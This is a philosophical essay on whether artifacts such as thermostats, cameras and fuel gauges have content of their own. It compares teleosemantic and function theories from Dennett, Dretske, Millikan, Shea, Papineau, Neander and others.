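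In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa also argue against the philosopher Andy Clark. They point out that there would have been no mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car. The invention is part of the history behind such an image, but it isn't what makes it an image of a car. Similarly, we would have no thoughts if our ancestors had not evolved brains, but it doesn't follow that evolution gives our thoughts their content.

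Supporters of teleosemantics would reply that evolution does more than this, since they think a frog's state is about flies because of its history of selection. Anyone who rejects their view needs another account of what gives a state its content, and Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have none. But even if selection fixes the content of the frog's state, the state hasn't borrowed that content from an earlier thought.

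Whether our content is derived may also matter less than it seems. Aizawa (2011), in *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?*, explains that the distinction concerns what gives something its content, not which content it has. A thought and an inscription can both have the content that the cat is hungry. So Dennett can be right that the list in your head and the list on paper both mean "milk, eggs", but wrong that they got this meaning in the same way.

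### Does derivation make content indeterminate?

Dennett also concludes that human content is indeterminate. A frog will swallow a lead pellet tossed to it. The signal from the frog's eye is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "dark moving patch", in which case the mistake occurs somewhere later in the frog's brain. This is the disjunction problem again, and Dennett deals with it by asking what the signal is for.

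Dennett thinks function narrows the possible contents but doesn't always leave a single answer. Many animals, from fish to humans, are especially sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked like this were other animals facing the viewer. The response might then mean "someone is looking at you". But the other animal could be a predator, a rival or a mate, and Dennett doubts there is a principled way to decide how much of this belongs in the content.

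Dennett says the same about some human words. Suppose a tribe uses "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and the tribe calls it "glug" too. If nothing in the tribe's past use or present habits distinguishes methane from gaseous hydrocarbons in general, Dennett holds that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

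These examples are plausible, but being derived isn't what makes the content indeterminate. An engineer's purpose makes a thermostat's content *more* definite. If evolved content is less definite, that is because selection, unlike an engineer, has no intention that singles out one description. Dennett replies that designers don't settle everything either, since someone trying to make a pocket watch could produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The example shows that a thing's best use can differ from its maker's purpose, but that doesn't make the purpose indefinite.

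Although Dennett treats Millikan as an ally, she thinks he greatly overstates the indeterminacy. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces their disagreement to two ways of predicting what something will do. From the design stance, we expect a thing to do what it was designed to do, so we expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the intentional stance more basic and uses it to interpret even evolution. Millikan considers the design stance more basic, because she thinks we can count on a creature to keep behaving rationally only if it was designed to be rational.

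The order matters because, on some theories, you can reinterpret one belief as long as you adjust the others to fit, and no fact determines which interpretation of the whole set is correct. Millikan answers that natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so there is nothing to adjust. There are facts about what selection favoured, even when we have too little evidence to discover them.

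She accepts only local indeterminacy. A peacock's tail is supposedly an awkward compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a sense organ under two competing pressures might similarly have ambiguous content. In the frog's case, she rules out "little dark speck", because specks as such don't help explain how catching things has helped frogs survive. But she finds no principled way to choose between "fly", "nutrition for a frog" and a description of particular proteins. When a trait changes its function, any uncertainty is temporary, and during the transition selection usually favours the trait for both jobs. On this view, evolution could be the source of all our content, and most of our thoughts could still have a fairly definite meaning.

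### Could the robot acquire content of its own?

Dretske drew a different conclusion from the robot example. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, Dretske says that we could in principle create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. The states that engineers install have only assigned functions, however accurately the engineers predict the robot's environment. But once the robot starts learning from that environment, some of its states may acquire functions that nobody assigned.

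Suppose the robot comes across a kind of charging station that nobody had imagined when it was built. One of its internal states happens to occur near these stations, and the robot learns to approach when it is in that state, because approaching has recharged its battery. The state now seems to have the function of indicating these stations. The robot's learning is not wholly independent of its engineers' purposes, since they decided that it should keep its battery charged, just as engineers decide what counts as success when they train a neural network. But the state's particular content did not come from anything they had in mind. On Dretske's view, if an engineer had foreseen the stations and installed the same state in advance in a second robot with the same wiring, that state would have only derived content.

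Fodor objects that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its content and the period in which it can be wrong. If the robot approaches a disused station in its third month and learning is over, the state is mistaken. If learning is still going on, the state may be coming to indicate disused stations as well, and then there is no mistake. Fodor asks whether anything marks the end of learning, and Dennett agrees that any line would be arbitrary.

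A vague boundary would not defeat the account if little depended on where it fell. We could say that a state's content depends on the occasions that explain why the robot kept the connection between the state and its behaviour. Disused stations never recharged the battery, so they aren't part of that explanation, no matter when the robot met them. But if another power source had also recharged the battery early on, we would still have to ask whether the state meant "charging station" or "anything that recharges me".

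Fodor's other objection is that learning can't explain the content of states that nobody learned. Dretske accepted this consequence, and told Dennett that he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs. He thought that we use beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an animal acquires during its own life. Dennett's counterexample is a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest before they can compete for its adoptive parents' attention. The cuckoo surely has no idea why it does this, but Dennett insists that the behaviour has a meaning for it.

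He argues that if trial and error can give a learned state a function during one lifetime, natural selection can do the same for an innate state over many generations. This is a good argument against Dretske's special treatment of learning, but it also weakens Dennett's comparison between evolution and engineering, because the engineers who built the robot began with a thought about what it should do, and neither learning nor natural selection needs to begin with one. If learning can give the robot's states content that is not derived from anyone else's, evolution could have done the same for the cuckoo's states and for ours.

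## Can a designed function fix content as an evolved one does?

Millikan's theory of functions covers both engineered devices and products of natural selection with one definition, even though engineers begin with an idea of what a device should do and natural selection doesn't. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can get a proper function.

A thing has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job partly because of features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did that job. Pumping blood is a direct proper function of the heart. A thing has a derived proper function if its producer has a job and normally does that job by making things of this kind. The product then shares the producer's job.

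An artifact gets a derived proper function from its maker's intention. Millikan argues that intentions also have proper functions, and that an intention's function matches its content. So an inventor's intention to keep a room warm has the function of keeping it warm. If the inventor carries out the intention by building a thermostat, the thermostat has that function too, whether or not it works. Her example is a can opener of a completely new design that fails to open cans, which is still a can opener even though it has no ancestors.

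Millikan says that her definition applies "univocally" (in a single sense) to organs, learned behaviour, words, customs and artifacts. She doesn't claim that ordinary speakers have it in mind, and compares it to the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which describes what water is rather than how people recognise it. If she is right, a thermostat's strip warmed by a lamp fails in the same sense as a diseased heart that can't pump.

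That makes error possible, but it doesn't settle whether the strip's content is its own. Calling the strip's function "derived" doesn't settle it either, because a derived proper function need not come from anyone's thoughts. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a baby who learns to recognise a particular person's face. The baby's new ability has the function of tracking that person, which it gets from a learning mechanism that probably evolved for tracking people by their faces. Nobody had to intend the baby to recognise this person. A thermostat's function, however, comes from an intention that is itself about temperature, which is why the strip's content looks borrowed.

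A factory-made thermostat may also have a direct proper function, since manufacturers copy a design that has kept rooms at a steady temperature. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga points out that on Millikan's theory an umbrella seems to have both a direct and a derived function, each of which is to keep off the rain. He regards this duplication as a flaw, but it matters for the origin of content because the derived function depends on what a maker had in mind and the direct function depends on what earlier umbrellas did.

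### What makes an artifact for one job and not another?

A common answer is that an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that it would take something like magic to transfer a maker's goal into a lifeless object. But a thing's function could be a relation to its maker, just as a house can belong to someone without any change in its bricks. Her historical examples are more convincing. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 mainly for dictation, talking books for the blind and recordings of people's last words, with music almost an afterthought, but playing music soon became its function.

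Some features of artifacts have functions that nobody has thought of. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths 1993) describes toolmakers who try out different shapes over many generations and copy the ones that work best. One shape may work better because it balances the tool, although no one realises this. Griffiths holds that balancing the tool is still the shape's function, because the better balance explains why the tools have that shape.

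Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from "use plans", which are series of actions that people take to reach a goal, such as putting water in a coffee pot and grounds in the filter to make coffee. On their theory, people are justified in ascribing a function to an object if they have good reason to believe that it has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of that capacity. They must also have passed the plan on to others or learned about it from its designer. Aspirin belongs to two plans, an occasional high dose for pain and a low daily dose to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet can be a painkiller or a blood thinner. Proper use means following a plan that society has made standard, so a screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener even though people sometimes open paint cans with one.

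Eaton explains artifact functions by selection and copying. People keep making forks because earlier forks were good at spearing food and carrying it to the mouth, so that is what forks are for, and a fork used only to scrub pots is still a fork. Selective breeding connects this idea to biology. Breeders gave Basset Hounds long, hanging ears because such ears trap the scent of small game. In the United States, where people no longer hunt much with these dogs, breeders keep the ears long because they are cute, so the ears have a new function although their shape is the same. Eaton thinks that breeding differs from natural selection only in degree, and that manufacturers who copy successful designs do much the same as breeders. She acknowledges that artifacts have no genes and don't reproduce themselves.

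Griffiths shows that a breeder's purpose and a biological function can differ for the same feature. If breeders choose pigeons with long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons fly faster, the tail's designed function is to make the pigeon faster. Its biological function, Griffiths says, is to fool people into thinking that it is useful. Breeders can intend the tail to do something it has never done, but natural selection can only favour a feature for something it does.

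Prototypes are a problem for selection theories of function because no earlier version has done the job. Griffiths replies that a designer's choice among imagined alternatives is a kind of selection. He describes an old racing car whose designer gave it a tapered tail because of a false theory about drag. The tail never reduced drag on any real car, but it did on the cars the designer imagined, and for Griffiths that is enough to make reducing drag its function. This solves the problem only by relying on the designer's beliefs again.

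Artiga explains an artifact's function by both intention and copying. In a paradigm case, someone intends an object to do a job, and people have reproduced objects of that type partly because earlier ones did that job. An object that meets only one of these conditions still has a function, but a marginal one. An amulet against the evil eye has a function only because people intend it to protect them. A totem pole can have the function of strengthening a group's identity without anyone intending this, if people keep making totem poles because of that effect. Artiga also requires the person with the intention to have some control over the object, so someone at home can't make the Eiffel Tower a bird's nest just by deciding that it is one.

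On all these accounts, an ordinary factory-made thermostat is for controlling temperature. The accounts differ about a one-off prototype, and about a thermostat that someone has taken off the wall and used as a doorstop.

| Account | One-off prototype | Factory-made thermostat | Thermostat reused as a doorstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | For controlling temperature, even if it never works | For controlling temperature, because its designer meant it to | Still for controlling temperature; also for holding the door only if users' intentions count |
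| Millikan | Has a derived function from the inventor's intention | Has a derived function, and a direct one from earlier thermostats | Works as a doorstop, but this is not its proper function |
| Houkes and Vermaas | Has a function once the inventor has good reason to think it works and has explained its use | Has a function within a standard use plan | Can be a doorstop within a new plan, but this is not its proper use |
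| Eaton | Has no selected function until people copy it for what it does | For controlling temperature, because that is why people copied earlier ones | Gets no new function |
| Artiga | Has a marginal function | Is a paradigm case | Has a marginal function as a doorstop in addition to its main one |

The accounts differ on what counts as an error. On Eaton's account, unlike Dretske's, a family who kept their doorbell as a leak alarm would not change which rings were mistakes, because people make doorbells to announce visitors. Her account is stricter than Dennett's treatment of the coin detector in Panama, where choosing an existing device for a new job was enough to change its function. If manufacturers started making doorbells because they were good at detecting leaks, the bells' function would change. That function would still depend on what people want, but not on what any one person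 thinks about a particular bell.

### Does deliberate design give a device content of its own?

Shea holds that a designed function does not fix content as an evolved one does, although he counts design as a source of the functions on which content depends. He calls these task functions. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, and if either someone designed it to produce that outcome or the outcome has the right kind of history: it has contributed to the evolutionary success of similar systems, the system has learned to produce it through feedback, or it has helped an organism stay alive.

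Shea lists design separately because people can design things that no such history would preserve. A robot could be built to find its way to a power source by many different routes and then use the energy to blow itself up. He includes designed systems because they behave like the others, but then sets them aside, since what a system is designed to do depends on its designer's mental states. Design therefore "does not form part of our account of where underived content comes from".

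A theory that tries to explain thought without presupposing it can't begin with the thoughts of designers. But a designed machine might also acquire functions by learning, as Dretske thought the sleeper's robot could. Shea gives the example of a simple machine that moves along a line until it reaches a certain place. One internal state varies with its position, another holds the target, and the difference between them controls its wheels. If an engineer built the machine to reach that place, reaching it is a task function by design. Shea then supposes that there is a power source there, that the target setting changes at random from time to time, and that recharging fixes the current setting. Once the machine happens to recharge, it keeps returning to the same place. It has then learned to reach the power source, whatever the engineer intended.

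Shea also describes a version without learning, in which recharging keeps the machine running. However, under his formal definition only organisms can get a function from survival, so the version with learning is a better example of how a machine could get one.

A thermostat resembles this machine in some ways. It compares the current temperature with a setting, and it keeps the room near 20 °C in many kinds of weather. But an ordinary bimetallic thermostat doesn't learn and isn't an organism, so the only source of function left on Shea's list is evolutionary success. Shea includes cultural transmission in that condition, with human psychology in mind. If the copying of successful thermostats also counted, a factory-made thermostat would have a function that did not come from design alone, and its bimetallic strip would have some claim to content of its own.

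### Stipulating a meaning and building in a part

Shea distinguishes designing a system to produce certain outcomes from intending a representation to have a certain content, as a writer does with a sentence or a programmer with a database. Shea calls such content "directly derivative" because it comes straight from someone's intentions or beliefs and doesn't depend on task functions. Dretske's contrast between coins on a table and fuel gauges is related, but it concerns whether people have to make the signs depend on what they represent.

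Suppose a manufacturer adds a red warning lamp to a thermostat, and the manual says red means the boiler needs servicing. The manufacturer could have chosen a different colour or given red a different meaning. Anyone who wants to know what the lamp means has to find out what the manufacturer decided.

An engineer could build a working thermostat while being wrong about what its metal strip responds to. Suppose he wants a device that keeps a room near 20 °C. He tries many strips and keeps one made of brass and steel because it works. The strip responds to temperature, but he believes that it responds to humidity and says so in the manual. If his belief about the strip determined its content, the strip would represent humidity.

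On Shea's account, an internal state's dependence on the world determines its content when that dependence explains, in the right way, how the system performs its task. The strip's dependence on temperature explains how this device keeps the room near 20 °C, and humidity plays no part in that explanation. So if the strip represents anything, it represents temperature, even though nobody has ever thought that it does. Its content therefore can't be copied from the engineer's thoughts about it.

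The engineer's purposes still matter, since keeping the room near 20 °C counts as success only because he wanted the device to do that. Facts about metal and heat determine only how the strip helps to achieve it. The strip's content is therefore less directly derived than the warning lamp's, but it is still derived, since original content can't depend on anyone else's purposes. The engineer's thought could be merely a cause only if something other than his purpose determined what counts as success.

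A history of copying might let a designed function fix content as an evolved one does. Engineers' thoughts helped cause the first thermostats, but someone who accepts Eaton's account can say that the millionth thermostat has its function because earlier ones kept rooms at a steady temperature. An obvious reply is that people copied those thermostats only because they wanted steady temperatures, so human purposes still determine what a thermostat is supposed to do.

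The example of basset hounds weakens this reply. Breeders who wanted dogs to track small game bred from those that tracked it well. If some state of a hound's brain represents the scent of a rabbit, it would be odd to say that the state borrowed this content from the breeders. They need not have thought about the dog's brain, and their wishes affected only which dogs had puppies. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a thermostat's functions come only from people, while a hound's do not. Dogs could smell long before anyone bred them, and a hound also learns about scents during its life. Copying therefore gives a thermostat a weaker claim to content of its own than the hound has.

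### A thermostat that came together by accident

If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can differ in whether they have a function. Millikan imagines molecules coming together by accident to form an exact double of you. On her definition, pumping blood is not the proper function of the double's heart, nor is helping it find its way about the proper function of its eyes. If content also depends on proper functions, the double has no thoughts, although it would talk just as you do. Philosophers often call such a creature Swampman, because in one version lightning creates it in a swamp. Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts, and conclude that content can't depend on history.

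Millikan compares the double to fool's gold. It has the features by which we recognise functions, but it lacks the history that normally produces them. In our world, anything so complicated and apparently purposeful always has the right history, so its present abilities are a reliable sign that it has functions. Litmus paper turning red is likewise a reliable sign of acid, but it isn't what makes something an acid. Because her theory is about what functions are, she doesn't think an imaginary counterexample can refute it.

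A critic could object that present abilities are what matter and history is only the usual sign of them. Millikan replies that present abilities can't explain failure. A broken can opener has no ability to open cans, and she thinks it absurd to ask exactly which features it must share with a working one to count as a broken can opener. Its history explains why it is *supposed* to open cans. No part of the accidental double is supposed to do anything, so no part of it could be defective. She also suspects that people resist historical accounts because they assume that our intentions are wholly present to consciousness, which facts about our evolution are not. She rejects that assumption.

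Shea gives a simpler example. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a robot that moves along a bench and always stops at the same place. A random event then changes one of its settings, and it now always stops somewhere else. Shea thinks that nothing about the robot determines whether it is failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But if the robot had been recharging at a power source at its original stopping place, its new behaviour would be a failure.

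Shea makes the same point about two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is making a mistake. After a while, reaching the grapes has helped keep the first monkey alive and taught it to keep reaching that way, so getting grapes becomes a function of its behaviour. The second monkey's habit has had no such effects. An accidental duplicate would therefore begin without content but could soon acquire some. Shea finds this much easier to accept than what purely evolutionary theories imply, which is that the duplicate would still have no content after a long life. But his account sets aside beliefs and conscious states, and it is Swampman's thoughts that make people doubt historical theories.

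The objection also gives no reason to prefer evolved functions to designed ones, because both depend on the past. Historical theories seem more plausible for thermostats than for people. Suppose the earthquake presses brass and steel together next to an electrical contact and a heater, and the result happens to keep the workshop near 20 °C. Later, a lamp warms the strip and the workshop cools to 16 °C. The strip responds to temperature just as one in a factory-made thermostat would, but it is hard to see what has gone wrong, because nobody built the device to keep the workshop warm and it is not a copy of anything that kept a room warm.

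Running for another year would not give this device a function on Shea's account, since it doesn't learn and isn't an organism. If the owner of the workshop found it and decided to heat the room with it, Artiga's theory would give it a marginal function, and it could be part of one of Houkes and Vermaas's use plans. On the theories of Millikan and Eaton, it would only be working as a thermostat. If people made copies of it because it worked, the copies would have the proper function that the original lacked.

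## Does a camera represent anything if nothing inside it uses the image?

A film camera's function is to record the scene in front of its lens. People designed it to do this, and manufacturers copied earlier cameras that did it well. But no part of the camera uses the picture. This matters on Millikan's theory of content because she argues in "Biosemantics" (1989) that a signal represents something only if it passes from a producer to a consumer, and that its content depends on the conditions the consumer needs, not on what causes the signal.

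### The bacterium and the monkeys

One of Millikan's examples comes from Dretske. Some bacteria that live in water contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope downwards, so a bacterium that swims along them heads for the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains. The mud contains little oxygen, and oxygen is poisonous to the bacteria in the example. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, a bacterium may swim up instead and die.

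Dretske asked whether magnetosomes misrepresent anything when a bar magnet changes the local direction of magnetic north, and he found the case ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw two plausible descriptions of their function. If it is to indicate where the oxygen-free mud is, they have misrepresented its location. If it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they have not misrepresented anything, because the magnet really has changed that direction. Natural selection can't have favoured one function without the other, since the magnetosomes indicate the mud only by indicating north.

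Millikan looks instead at what responds to the magnets. The mechanism that makes the bacterium swim in the direction of the pull has the job of getting it to oxygen-free water. It can do this only if the pull is towards such water, whatever causes the pull. So the pull represents oxygen-free water in that direction, and the bar magnet makes that representation false. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, points out that the oxygen does not cause the pull. On Millikan's theory, then, a signal can be about something that has no part in producing it.

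Real bacteria are more complicated. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes laboratory bacteria that swim north in response to high levels of oxygen, so magnetism is not the only thing that affects where they go. It also reports that some bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim south. To say what the pull represents in those bacteria, Millikan would have to know what swimming south did for their ancestors.

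In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives the example of Kenya's vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls mean. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means that an eagle is coming. It would mean the same even if monkeys also gave the call for low-flying planes and fast-moving clouds.

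Most eagle calls could even be false. A needless glance at the sky does a monkey little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal, so selection might favour monkeys that call at the slightest sign of one. Papineau doesn't claim that real vervets do this. But the calls would still mean that an eagle is present, because they have helped listeners only when one was.

Papineau's general rule is that if a consumer responds to a signal with some behaviour in order to achieve an end, the signal represents the condition that ensures the behaviour will achieve that end.

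### The conditions on producer and consumer

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, states the conditions more exactly. Slightly simplified, a signal R represents a state of affairs S if:

1. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making R when S obtains.
2. The consumer has the function of bringing about a certain effect.
3. The least detailed explanation of how such consumers have brought about that effect in the past has to mention S.

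Beavers, for example, slap the water with their tails when there is danger, and other beavers respond by hiding. Hiding has helped them when there was danger and wasted their time when there wasn't, so the slap represents danger.

The beavers also needed oxygen to escape. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain why the slap doesn't represent oxygen too. The time and place of a slap correspond to the time and place of danger, but not to anything about oxygen. The same reasoning applies to a fuel gauge. A driver who stops for petrol needs a working pump, but the needle's position corresponds only to the level in the tank.

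The condition on the producer excludes signs that are merely useful. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of quail tracks, from which an animal can learn where quail are. Pheasants in a neighbouring area may leave identical tracks. An animal that follows those tracks in search of quail is mistaken, but the tracks themselves are not false, because birds' feet don't have the function of leaving tracks for anyone to follow. A camera, by contrast, has the function of making pictures for people to look at. Millikan counts artifacts among the things that have proper functions, so her theory of content can apply to cameras.

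Each photograph is new, however, and has no history of use. It can still have a derived proper function, as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin does. Ryder and colleagues explain that the pattern gets its function from the mechanism that matches the skin to whatever the chameleon is on. Similarly, each photograph gets its function from the camera's function of making the image match whatever is in front of the lens.

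The conditions therefore apply to kinds of signal, and a signal can represent something even if nothing uses it, as long as its kind meets them. A beaver's slap means danger even when no other beaver is close enough to hear it. If a camera falls into the sea before anyone develops the film, the pictures on the film still represent what was in front of the lens, because people look at pictures of that kind. On Millikan's theory, the pictures would fail to represent anything only if nobody had any use for such pictures.

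### Four devices and their consumers

The table applies these conditions to the thermostat and the other three devices. It assumes that design or copying can give their parts functions.

| Device and signal | Consumer | Consumer's job | Content this would give the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film camera: the image on the film | A viewer, outside the camera | Finding out or remembering what a scene looked like | How the scene looked when someone took the picture |
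| Fuel gauge: the position of the needle | The driver, outside the gauge | Refuelling before the tank is empty | How much petrol is in the tank |
| Self-focusing camera: the part of the image signal that varies with sharpness | The lens motor, inside the camera | Moving the lens until the image is sharp | Whether the image is sharp |
| Thermostat: the bend of the strip | The circuit that switches the heater, inside the thermostat | Keeping the room near the chosen temperature | Whether the room needs heating |

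The self-focusing camera has an internal consumer, the focus motor, but it uses only information about focus. If you photograph a dog, the motor uses the sharpness of the dog's outline, and it would do the same for a garden gate. Nothing in the camera works better because the picture is of a dog. Without a viewer, then, the camera could represent the image as blurred, but the picture could not represent the dog.

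The consumer theory gives the thermostat's strip an imprecise content. The strip bends more at 12 °C than at 15 °C, but the circuit keeps the heater on at both temperatures. If the circuit is the only consumer, nothing uses the difference, so the strip represents only that the room needs heating. If the strip also moved a pointer over a scale, people could read the temperature from it, and their use would give the strip a more precise content.

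The theory also gives a reason to say that the strip is about the room and not just its own metal. Switching the heater on helps keep the room at 20 °C only if the room is cold. So when the lamp keeps the contacts open in a cold room, the strip misrepresents the room.

It is harder to say what a photograph represents than what a fuel gauge does, because people use photographs in many ways. Drivers use fuel gauges for roughly the same purpose, but one person may use a photograph to identify a guest at a party while another uses it to estimate the height of a building. These uses require different things to be true, so the most plausible content is something that most of them require, perhaps that the things in front of the lens looked as the picture shows them.

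Even if the developing chemicals count as a consumer of the pattern on the film, their work still depends on a viewer, because they make a picture for someone to look at. They might count as a consumer because they respond to the pattern before anyone sees a picture, and Papineau allows consumers whose job is to make further representations. In vision, for example, one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to represent whole objects.

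A consumer doesn't have to be a separate part. Ryder and colleagues report that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this issue by citing research suggesting that rats have internal maps but no separate part that reads them. Millikan agrees that no separate reader is needed and that the same parts can belong to both producer and consumer. So the absence of a part resembling a viewer doesn't show that a device lacks a consumer. One has to ask whether any of the device's work depends on the signal being right. None of a film camera's work depends on what the picture shows.

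### Does a human consumer make the content derived?

The driver's being outside the fuel gauge doesn't by itself make the needle's content derived. A monkey that hears an alarm call is also outside the caller, and Papineau says his account works the same way whether the producer and consumer are in one animal or two.

How the consumer uses the signal matters more. Papineau accepts the common idea that a representation's meaning depends on how someone interprets it, but he takes interpreting a signal to mean acting appropriately. So an alarm call gets its meaning from what the monkey that hears it does, not from a further thought whose own content we would have to explain.

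Drivers usually both think that the tank is nearly empty and stop for petrol. Even if we leave out the thought and say that the needle means "nearly empty" because that is when stopping is worthwhile, its content is still derived, because it depends on what people want. Stopping is worthwhile because the driver wants to get somewhere, and carmakers fit gauges for people who want this.

Another option is to treat the gauge and the driver as one representing system. The driver's purposes then belong to part of the system, so its content doesn't depend on an outside user, although it still depends partly on the carmaker. The content of a signal in an animal's visual system likewise depends on what other parts of the animal do with it, and nobody calls that content derived for that reason.

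However, this gives the gauge no content of its own. By the same reasoning, a shopper and a shopping list would form a system with original content, but only because the shopper already had such content.

Content doesn't become original just because the part that uses it is inside the device. A thermostat's circuit is in the same housing as the strip it responds to, but an engineer assigned the circuit its job. By contrast, nobody assigned a monkey the response of looking up when it hears an alarm call, even though the call comes from another animal.

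### The view that a producer is enough

On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Karen Neander gives a similar account of perception. She says a sensory system has the function of responding to something if selection favoured it for producing a certain state when that thing was present. The state represents what the system is supposed to respond to. Artiga points out that on theories like these, the consumer of a state, meaning whatever uses it, plays no essential part in determining what the state represents.

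Neander has to explain why a frog's visual state represents a moving object and not the light that reaches the eye, since the frog can respond to the object only by responding to the light. She answers that selection favoured frogs that responded to the light because this enabled them to respond to the object, and not the other way round.

Her theory is about perception, but one could extend it to cameras by replacing selection with design. On this view, the image represents the scene because the film is designed to respond to light in order to record the scene. The picture would have this content even if no viewer had ever used such pictures. If light leaked into the camera and left a white streak across the image of a street, the picture would misrepresent the street.

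Dretske's and Millikan's views agree about ordinary photographs, even those nobody ever looks at, but they differ in the following case. Suppose an artist invents a new kind of camera that records the street on a plate and then melts the plate before anyone can see it. She intends the recordings to be accurate but never used. On Dretske's view, they can represent the street if she has given the camera the function of recording it, whereas on Millikan's view they represent nothing, however closely they resemble the street, because they have no consumer.

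Natural selection is unlikely to produce anything like a camera that has nothing inside it to use the image. It can favour a sensory system only if the system's signals affect the animal, so even on Neander's theory animals normally have something that uses those signals. The dispute about animals is therefore mostly about which content a signal has. Neander thinks the frog represents something small, dark and moving, while Millikan thinks it represents food. But a designer can give a device the function of recording without providing any use for the record, so the two sides can also disagree about whether an artifact has any content.

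Millikan argues that carrying information can't be a signal's function. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, a signal's function is the effect that explains why signals of that kind continue to exist. But whether a signal carries information depends on how it was caused, not on its effects. Neander can avoid this argument by assigning the function to the system that produces the signal. Responding to red is something a visual system does, and selection can favour a system for doing it.

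Another of Millikan's arguments concerns signals that are correct by accident. If a fuel gauge sticks at "half" and the tank happens to be half full, the needle helps the driver as much as a working gauge would, although its position no longer depends on the petrol. Millikan concludes that producers are for making true representations, not for making them in a particular way. But someone who thinks a producer is enough for representation can agree that the needle is correct, because it is where a working gauge would put it when the tank is half full.

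### What would decide between them?

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show that a consumer theory can make content too remote from what an animal responds to. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, even if no living kimu could recognise one. Pietroski thinks it means that something is red. He says the kimu would eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

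Neander's theory supports Pietroski's view. Millikan accepts that the brain state is about the snorf, but she thinks the example seems strange partly because it attributes the content of one part of the brain to the whole animal. She also points out that some states, such as beliefs about the future, are about things that don't cause them.

A device could raise the same problem. Suppose a farmer fits a henhouse with a light sensor and a motor that opens the door at dawn, because the local foxes hunt at night. One morning, a fox is waiting outside in full daylight. The sensor's signal is correct if it means "it is light" but false if it means "the hens will be safe outside". It seems more natural to say that the sensor worked and the farmer's plan failed.

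A consumer theory can allow this if it describes the motor's job narrowly. Papineau ties content to a consumer's specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it can do that even if damaged lungs prevent oxygen from circulating. If the motor's specific function is to open the door in daylight, the signal means that it is light outside. Keeping the hens safe is a further aim, as circulating oxygen is for the heart.

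The thermostat's anticipator, a small wire that warms the strip so that the furnace stops early, seems to fit a consumer theory better. If the strip's function is to indicate the room's present temperature, the wire makes it less accurate. But the circuit needs the contacts to open when the room requires no more heat from the furnace, and the wire helps them open at the right moment, which explains why engineers don't regard its heat as an error. An opponent could reply that the strip and the wire together have a more complicated function, but the most obvious reason for assigning them that function is what the circuit has to do.

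Neander and the philosopher Peter Schulte appeal instead to the science of perception. Scientists usually explain how an animal recognises food by supposing that its visual system first represents surface features such as size and movement. A theory on which the system represents only "food" leaves out that stage. This is a good reason to care about what a producer responds to. But a mechanic repairing the henhouse door also needs to know that its sensor responds to light, and can say that the sensor indicates light without claiming that it represents anything.

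The main issue is what calling a signal false adds to calling its producer faulty. Suppose light leaks into the artist's camera and leaves a white streak on the plate. Both sides can agree that the camera has malfunctioned. Calling the plate false as well explains nothing, because nothing will ever act on it. If an ordinary photograph has the same streak, a viewer may conclude that there was a beam of light across the street, and the picture's falsity helps explain the mistake. This is a reason to say that a signal represents something only if it has a consumer, even if its exact content also depends on what the producer can respond to.

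## How much must a device do with a signal to count as using it?

When someone pulls the trigger of a flintlock pistol, a piece of flint strikes steel and makes a spark, which sets off the powder. The flint and steel have the job of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the job of exploding when a spark reaches it. So the spark has a producer and a consumer, as Millikan's theory requires of a representation, and it would seem to represent that someone has pulled the trigger.

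The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses this pistol example to argue that Millikan's conditions are too easy to meet. They do exclude some links in causal chains. When the biceps contracts, the forearm moves, but the contraction represents nothing, because the bones don't have the function of doing something different in response to it. The powder does have the function of exploding, so the pistol can't be excluded for the same reason. It can't be excluded for being an artifact either, since Millikan's account of functions covers artifacts too.

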